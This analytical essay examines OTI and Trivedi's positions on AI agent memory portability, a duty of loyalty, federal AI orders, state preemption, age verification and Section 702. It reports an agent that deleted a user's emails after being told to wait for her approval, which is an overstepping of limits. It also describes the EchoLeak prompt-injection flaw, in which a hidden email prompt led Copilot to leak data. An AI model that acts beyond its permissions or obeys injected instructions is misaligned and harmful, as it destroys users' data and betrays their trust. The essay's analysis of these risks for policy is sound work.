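Steinberg and Trivedi first recommend that users be able to see and control what an agent remembers, because the right to move data to another company is of little use if users don't know what the data contains. They put security measures second, because moving insecure data would spread the risk. They put portability last, although they consider it urgent and already achievable.

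They want to give users control through dashboards where people can view, edit and delete an agent's memories across services. They also want plain-language notices when a user connects a new service, default time limits on keeping health and financial data, and a "memory-free" mode for settings such as health care and law.

For security, they recommend separating memories by user, session and tool, so that a breach of one doesn't expose the rest, and keeping signed action logs. If an agent renewing someone's driver's license sends an outdated medical record and the person loses a benefit as a result, a log could show which document the agent sent, when and to whom. A cryptographic signature would reveal whether anyone had changed the log afterward, but it wouldn't prove that the log was complete or that the agent's explanation for choosing the document was true.

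The last step would let users take an agent's memory to a competitor. They would give permission separately for each topic and could withdraw it later. Steinberg and Trivedi also want ways to dispute and override an agent's important decisions.

The order makes sense, but the first step requires a lot of effort from users. In 2024, Trivedi argued that people can't protect their privacy by reading notices and clicking "agree." A dashboard covering dozens of services could easily become another thing nobody reads. The default time limits are probably more valuable because they work even if the user does nothing.

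Portable memory can also conflict with minimization. Someone who switches agents may leave years of health and financial information with the old company and give a second copy to the new one. The memory may include details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to the transfer. Trivedi and his co-signers told the FTC a few months later that one person's data can reveal information about others. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring the old company to delete its copy after the transfer. Steinberg and Trivedi would let users delete memories but don't make deletion part of switching.

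### Competition and the duty of loyalty

Steinberg and Trivedi want portability partly to protect competition. They expect AI models to become similar in quality, so that companies compete on how much information their agents have about each user. The more someone uses an agent, the more information it gathers about them, the more useful it becomes, and the less willing they are to leave. Steinberg and Trivedi call this a "context flywheel" and fear it could entrench companies like Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. MCP alone doesn't solve the problem, because a rival agent can connect to the same calendar and email but starts without the preferences and history the old one has built up.

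This could well happen, but they give no measurements of how much losing memory discourages switching. They say portability may be easier with AI than with earlier technologies. One likely reason is that a language model can read another agent's notes in ordinary English, without a matching database format. If so, the flywheel may be weaker than they fear, and control over access could matter more. They note that companies are already restricting outsiders' connections to their services while giving their own agents better ones.

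Portability also wouldn't stop an agent from favoring the company that runs it. Steinberg and Trivedi therefore call for a *duty of loyalty*, a legal obligation to act in the user's interest rather than the platform's. They give it only a couple of sentences and leave it out of their recommendations.

Genasci Smith and colleagues develop the idea much further and would place the duty on the companies that build and deploy agents, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. A company running an AI travel agent, for example, could not have it book an expensive affiliated hotel while hiding cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Companies would also have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent and get informed consent before using its data for advertising or model training. The agent would need the user's approval for certain high-stakes actions.

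Users would rarely notice a breach of this duty, and each would usually lose only a little money. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits alone can't enforce it. The private right of action OTI supported in APRA has a similar limit, because it helps only people who can tell that a company has wronged them.

### How the brief has held up

Steinberg and Trivedi got one of their main security examples partly wrong. They describe EchoLeak as a 2024 incident in which a prompt hidden in an email made an agent leak private information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found and that became public in June 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack is possible, but there was no known theft.

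Their claim that MCP lacked a standard method for authenticating agents or delegating access was also only partly right. A March 2025 revision had already added an authorization system based on OAuth, a common standard that gives an app limited access to an account without revealing the user's password. But Genasci Smith and colleagues found that authorization was still optional in August 2026 and that developers used it unevenly. Steinberg and Trivedi were right that agents needed a better way to identify themselves. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent typically presents its user's credentials, so a bank sees the user and can't tell what the agent has permission to do.

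Some of the governance Steinberg and Trivedi wanted has begun to appear. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, so a single AI company no longer controls it. That is industry governance, but they had also called for federal standards and rules against discrimination between services. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards. One of its early questions is whether existing identity systems could be extended to agents.

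Their description of consumer agents as fragile is out of date. They cited an agent that took an hour to order cupcakes, and they hoped to gather evidence before agents became widespread. By August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues described agents that transact for millions of consumers. Amazon's agent can buy products from other retailers' sites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. OTI's division of agents into personal, workplace and infrastructure types has held up better than its account of what they can do, and the Stanford brief still uses it.

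More capable agents have also made narrow permissions more important. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, had deleted emails from her inbox. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. A signed log could have helped her work out what had happened, but only a technical limit on the agent's ability to delete would have saved the emails.

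## Where does he stand on federal AI policy, state laws and surveillance?

Trivedi thinks states should not make people prove their age online until there is a way to do it without revealing their identity. He has argued this in two co-written pieces and a press statement. He appears to have published nothing in his own name on the federal AI orders, attempts to block state AI laws or the renewal of Section 702. The evidence on those subjects is mostly filings and posts by New America and OTI.

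### From Biden's AI order to Trump's

President Biden's October 2023 executive order led to NTIA's consultation on open models and also covered the government's own use of AI. New America's *Unpacking the White House’s Executive Order on AI* (2023) praised Biden for treating the prevention of harm as seriously as innovation. It was more critical of the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House, which fed into the order without "meaningful civil society input."

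Most of the practical detail came in draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Under the draft, an agency using AI to flag possible benefit fraud, for example, would have to assess the system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it. Because a wrong flag could deprive someone of a benefit, the agency would also have to notify the people it harmed and give them a way to seek a remedy.

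The Open Technology Institute (OTI) broadly supported the OMB guidance on AI. It made five recommendations in *OTI Welcomes OMB Guidance on AI, Suggests Improvements* (2023), covering public transparency, the discretion of agencies' chief AI officers, exemptions and remedies. These were sensible areas to focus on, because good rules achieve little if agencies can easily exempt systems from them.

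President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called for a new AI Action Plan. In a filing that March, New America (2025) tried to persuade his administration by pointing out that Trump himself had ordered agencies in 2020 to protect privacy and civil rights when they used AI. It asked OMB to keep the final version of the Biden-era guidance, and also asked for adequate funding for federal AI testing and no restrictions on open models. The filing is unsigned, but on open models it cites a November 2024 report by Trivedi and Meysenburg, so that part probably reflects his view.

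The filing's main argument is that people will adopt American AI only if they trust it, and that they will trust it only if the government insists on safety and fairness. This is plausible for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but less convincing as an account of global competition, given the success of Chinese open models abroad.

New America got some of what it wanted. OTI was one of 13 groups that asked OMB to keep requiring agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, Biometric Update reported. OMB replaced the guidance in April 2025 but kept the lists, along with minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The Action Plan, released that July, encouraged open models. This doesn't show that the filing changed anything, because many companies also wanted open models and the lists began under Trump. OTI endorsed a rival plan the day before the Action Plan came out, according to Open Technology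 Institute's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025).

### Should one federal rule replace state AI laws?

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The House put it into a large budget bill, with a narrow exemption for criminal laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, notes that Senator Ted Cruz's first Senate version dropped even that exemption and made only a "passing reference" to federal broadband funds. Later drafts would have required states to observe the moratorium if they wanted broadband money to connect rural homes. This condition helped the moratorium fit the rules for budget bills, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but must deal with spending or taxes.

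On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had asked Trivedi about European privacy law a year earlier, led the effort.

The case for a single national rule is stronger than that vote suggests. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If two states impose conflicting duties, it has to build two versions or withdraw from one state. If one state is stricter, the developer may follow that state's rules nationwide, so California legislators end up making policy for people in Ohio who never voted for them. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle these differences, but start-ups often can't. Daniel Castro added in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back against China. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R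 Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to set a national framework promptly.

But the moratorium would have removed state laws without putting a national rule in their place. The Center for American Progress argued that any preemption should come with enforceable federal protections. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought blanket preemption was probably unnecessary for the time being. No state was about to set policy for the whole country, and Colorado, which had passed the most sweeping law, was already considering changes before it took effect. Carnegie thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, especially where national security is involved.

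States have since begun regulating model development. California's SB 53, which regulates the largest AI developers, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws make a federal law on model development more useful than it would have been in 2025, but they don't justify overriding state laws on other subjects, such as AI in hiring.

Trivedi's complaint about the patchwork of state privacy laws resembles what the moratorium's supporters say about AI, but he was arguing for a strong federal law. This suggests that he would probably accept some preemption in exchange for such a law and oppose a moratorium that offered nothing in return.

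Trump renewed the push against state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. According to EPIC's summary, the Justice Department would sue states, and the Commerce Department would identify "onerous" laws and seek to deny broadband funding to states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission would work on a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission would issue a policy statement about certain state laws. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* objected that Trump was attacking state laws well before a lasting federal framework existed.

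A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. To block one, the administration has to win in court, persuade Congress to act, or put financial pressure on the state until it gives in. State AI laws were still taking effect in late 2026, so general preemption remained a goal.

### Texas's age checks

A 2023 Texas law, H.B. 1181, requires a website to verify visitors' ages if at least a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Texas's Online Age-Verification Law Must Be Overturned*, Coral and Trivedi (2025) argue that this differs from checking ID at a liquor store, because a customer there puts their driver's license back in their wallet, while someone who uploads a license to a website no longer controls who keeps it or sees it.

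Coral and Trivedi were most worried about what happens to the information after the check. Thieves could steal it, companies could sell it to data brokers, and governments could demand it. For this kind of website, the record could also reveal someone's sexual interests. They complained that the Texas law does nothing to stop verification companies from passing the information on. They named Yoti as one of these companies, although Yoti appears on OTI's list of past supporters. The law does ban websites and verification companies from retaining identifying information, but their article is less clear about this. The ban reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a company can pass data on without keeping it, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has deleted anything.

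Coral and Trivedi don't oppose every age check. They cite a 2022 review in which France's privacy regulator found that none of six methods combined reliable checks, coverage of the whole population and respect for privacy. The regulator also concluded that the technology for a better method already existed. The Open Technology Institute's *App Stores vs. Platforms* (2025), which Trivedi wrote with three colleagues, describes a method in which a trusted third party would confirm a person's age with tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, without learning which website the person was visiting.

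In the same post, the four authors reject a Meta-backed proposal to have app stores check ages. A teenager could avoid the check by opening a website in a browser, while adults would have to identify themselves even if they never looked at restricted content. They would rather each service check ages, and only for legally restricted content. This makes sense if the privacy-protecting system exists, but without it, people might have to show identification to many websites instead of one app store, which could easily be worse for privacy.

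The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 on June 27, 2025. The deciding question was how strictly courts should review it. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it has a compelling aim and that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the aim must be important and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

The majority chose the intermediate test. It reasoned that a state may keep this material from children, who have no constitutional right to see it, and that this power includes the power to ask for proof of age. In the majority's view, adults have a right to the material but not a right to avoid the check, so the law burdens them only incidentally. The Texas Tribune quotes the majority's conclusion that age verification falls "within a State’s authority to prevent children from accessing sexually explicit content."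 The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, though they thought the law might survive even that.

Trivedi responded three days later in the Open Technology Institute's *SCOTUS’ Decision to Uphold the Texas Age Verification Law* (2025), saying the Court had lowered the bar for age-verification laws and ignored the risks to privacy and security. "Ignored" is slightly too strong, because the majority mentioned privacy but trusted that websites and verification companies had good reason to protect their users. EPIC's *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025) criticized the decision more carefully, arguing that it gives legislatures too little incentive to require verification methods that protect privacy.

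He also warned states not to treat the ruling as a "blank check" for age checks across the internet. So far, he has been mostly right about how courts would read it. Lower courts have continued to block laws that require age checks on social media and general-purpose websites, according to the digital rights group EFF. But the Supreme Court has let Texas enforce its app-store age law while a challenge continues, the privacy software company Osano reported. That law requires the kind of check Trivedi had argued against. Bloomberg Government's *Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash* counted 24 state laws passed since 2023 that require age checks for pornography.

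Trivedi's objection to a state law that makes people hand over sensitive data does not show that he dislikes state regulation, since he would have the same reason to object if Congress passed it. The Open Technology Institute (OTI) has also sided with states, helping a state agency respond to federal demands for wider access to residents' data and publishing guidance for others in the same position. In both cases, OTI was trying to limit who could get personal information.

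### Section 702 and the warrant dispute

Under Section 702, the government may collect foreign intelligence by targeting a foreigner whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States. It may not target Americans, or anyone inside the country. A special court approves the program's rules for up to a year at a time but doesn't approve individual targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The government can then require American communications companies to hand over a target's messages.

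The program has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool* (2026), and some of them talk to Americans. If a business owner in Ohio emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target, the government gets both sides of the conversation. An FBI agent may later search the stored messages for the business owner's name without the warrant normally needed to read that person's email.

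Critics want a court to approve such searches first. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, reminded Congress that it had passed the underlying 1978 law after the government spied on civil rights activists, antiwar protesters and political opponents. In 2023, a majority of members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Trivedi's former employer, also recommended court approval, though they found the program valuable. Trivedi had left the board years earlier, so its report isn't evidence of his opinion.

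The intelligence agencies reply that they collected the messages lawfully and often need to search them quickly. If a foreign hacker they are watching breaks into an American hospital's network, searching the messages for the hospital's name could show what the hacker is after in time to warn the hospital. In CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, an FBI adviser, Mike Herrington, says that "every passing minute" can matter during a breach. A warrant could take days, and the FBI might be unable to get one because it would have no probable cause to suspect the victim of a crime.

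This is a good argument for exceptions. A law could let agents search in an emergency or with the victim's consent and still require a warrant when they want to investigate an American. A 2024 House proposal included such exceptions but failed on a tied vote. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years, with new limits on FBI searches but no general warrant requirement.

That renewal ran out in April 2026, and Congress extended it for ten days. On April 29, the House passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191. ABC News (2026) reported that the bill would increase criminal penalties for abuse and require the FBI to write a statement about its searches for information on Americans. The Senate didn't accept it, and the next day the two chambers agreed to extend the law to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

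Congress didn't pass another extension before the deadline. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat one in the Senate. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) described a similar failure in the House on June 11, the day before the law was due to lapse. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) noted a debate over what a lapse would mean. The surveillance didn't have to stop immediately, because court approvals already in force can generally continue until they expire.

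The Open Technology Institute (OTI) supported reforming Section 702 well before Trivedi joined it. *OTI’s Reform Priorities for Section 702 of the FISA Amendments Act*, written for the 2017 renewal debate, called for surveillance narrow enough that the government would no longer sweep up millions of Americans' communications. OTI's review of its 2025 work criticizes government surveillance at length but doesn't mention Section 702. It focuses on domestic agencies that collect personal information without clear limits on how they can reuse or combine it.

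AI makes those limits more important because software can go through all of a large archive, far more than an analyst could read, and pick out people nobody had thought to search for. A warrant rule that covers only searches for an American's name might not apply to this analysis. OTI has dealt with AI in intelligence work only briefly. Biden's guidance on federal AI exempted national security systems, and OTI welcomed a suggestion that intelligence agencies follow it anyway. OTI has paid more attention to the Department of Homeland Security, and New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) urged the department to keep telling the public which AI systems it uses.

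Agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers. The police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but an agency may be able to buy similar records that apps collect. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The next month, Trivedi urged the Senate to adopt data minimization, which would leave brokers with less to sell but wouldn't stop agencies from buying whatever companies could still lawfully collect.
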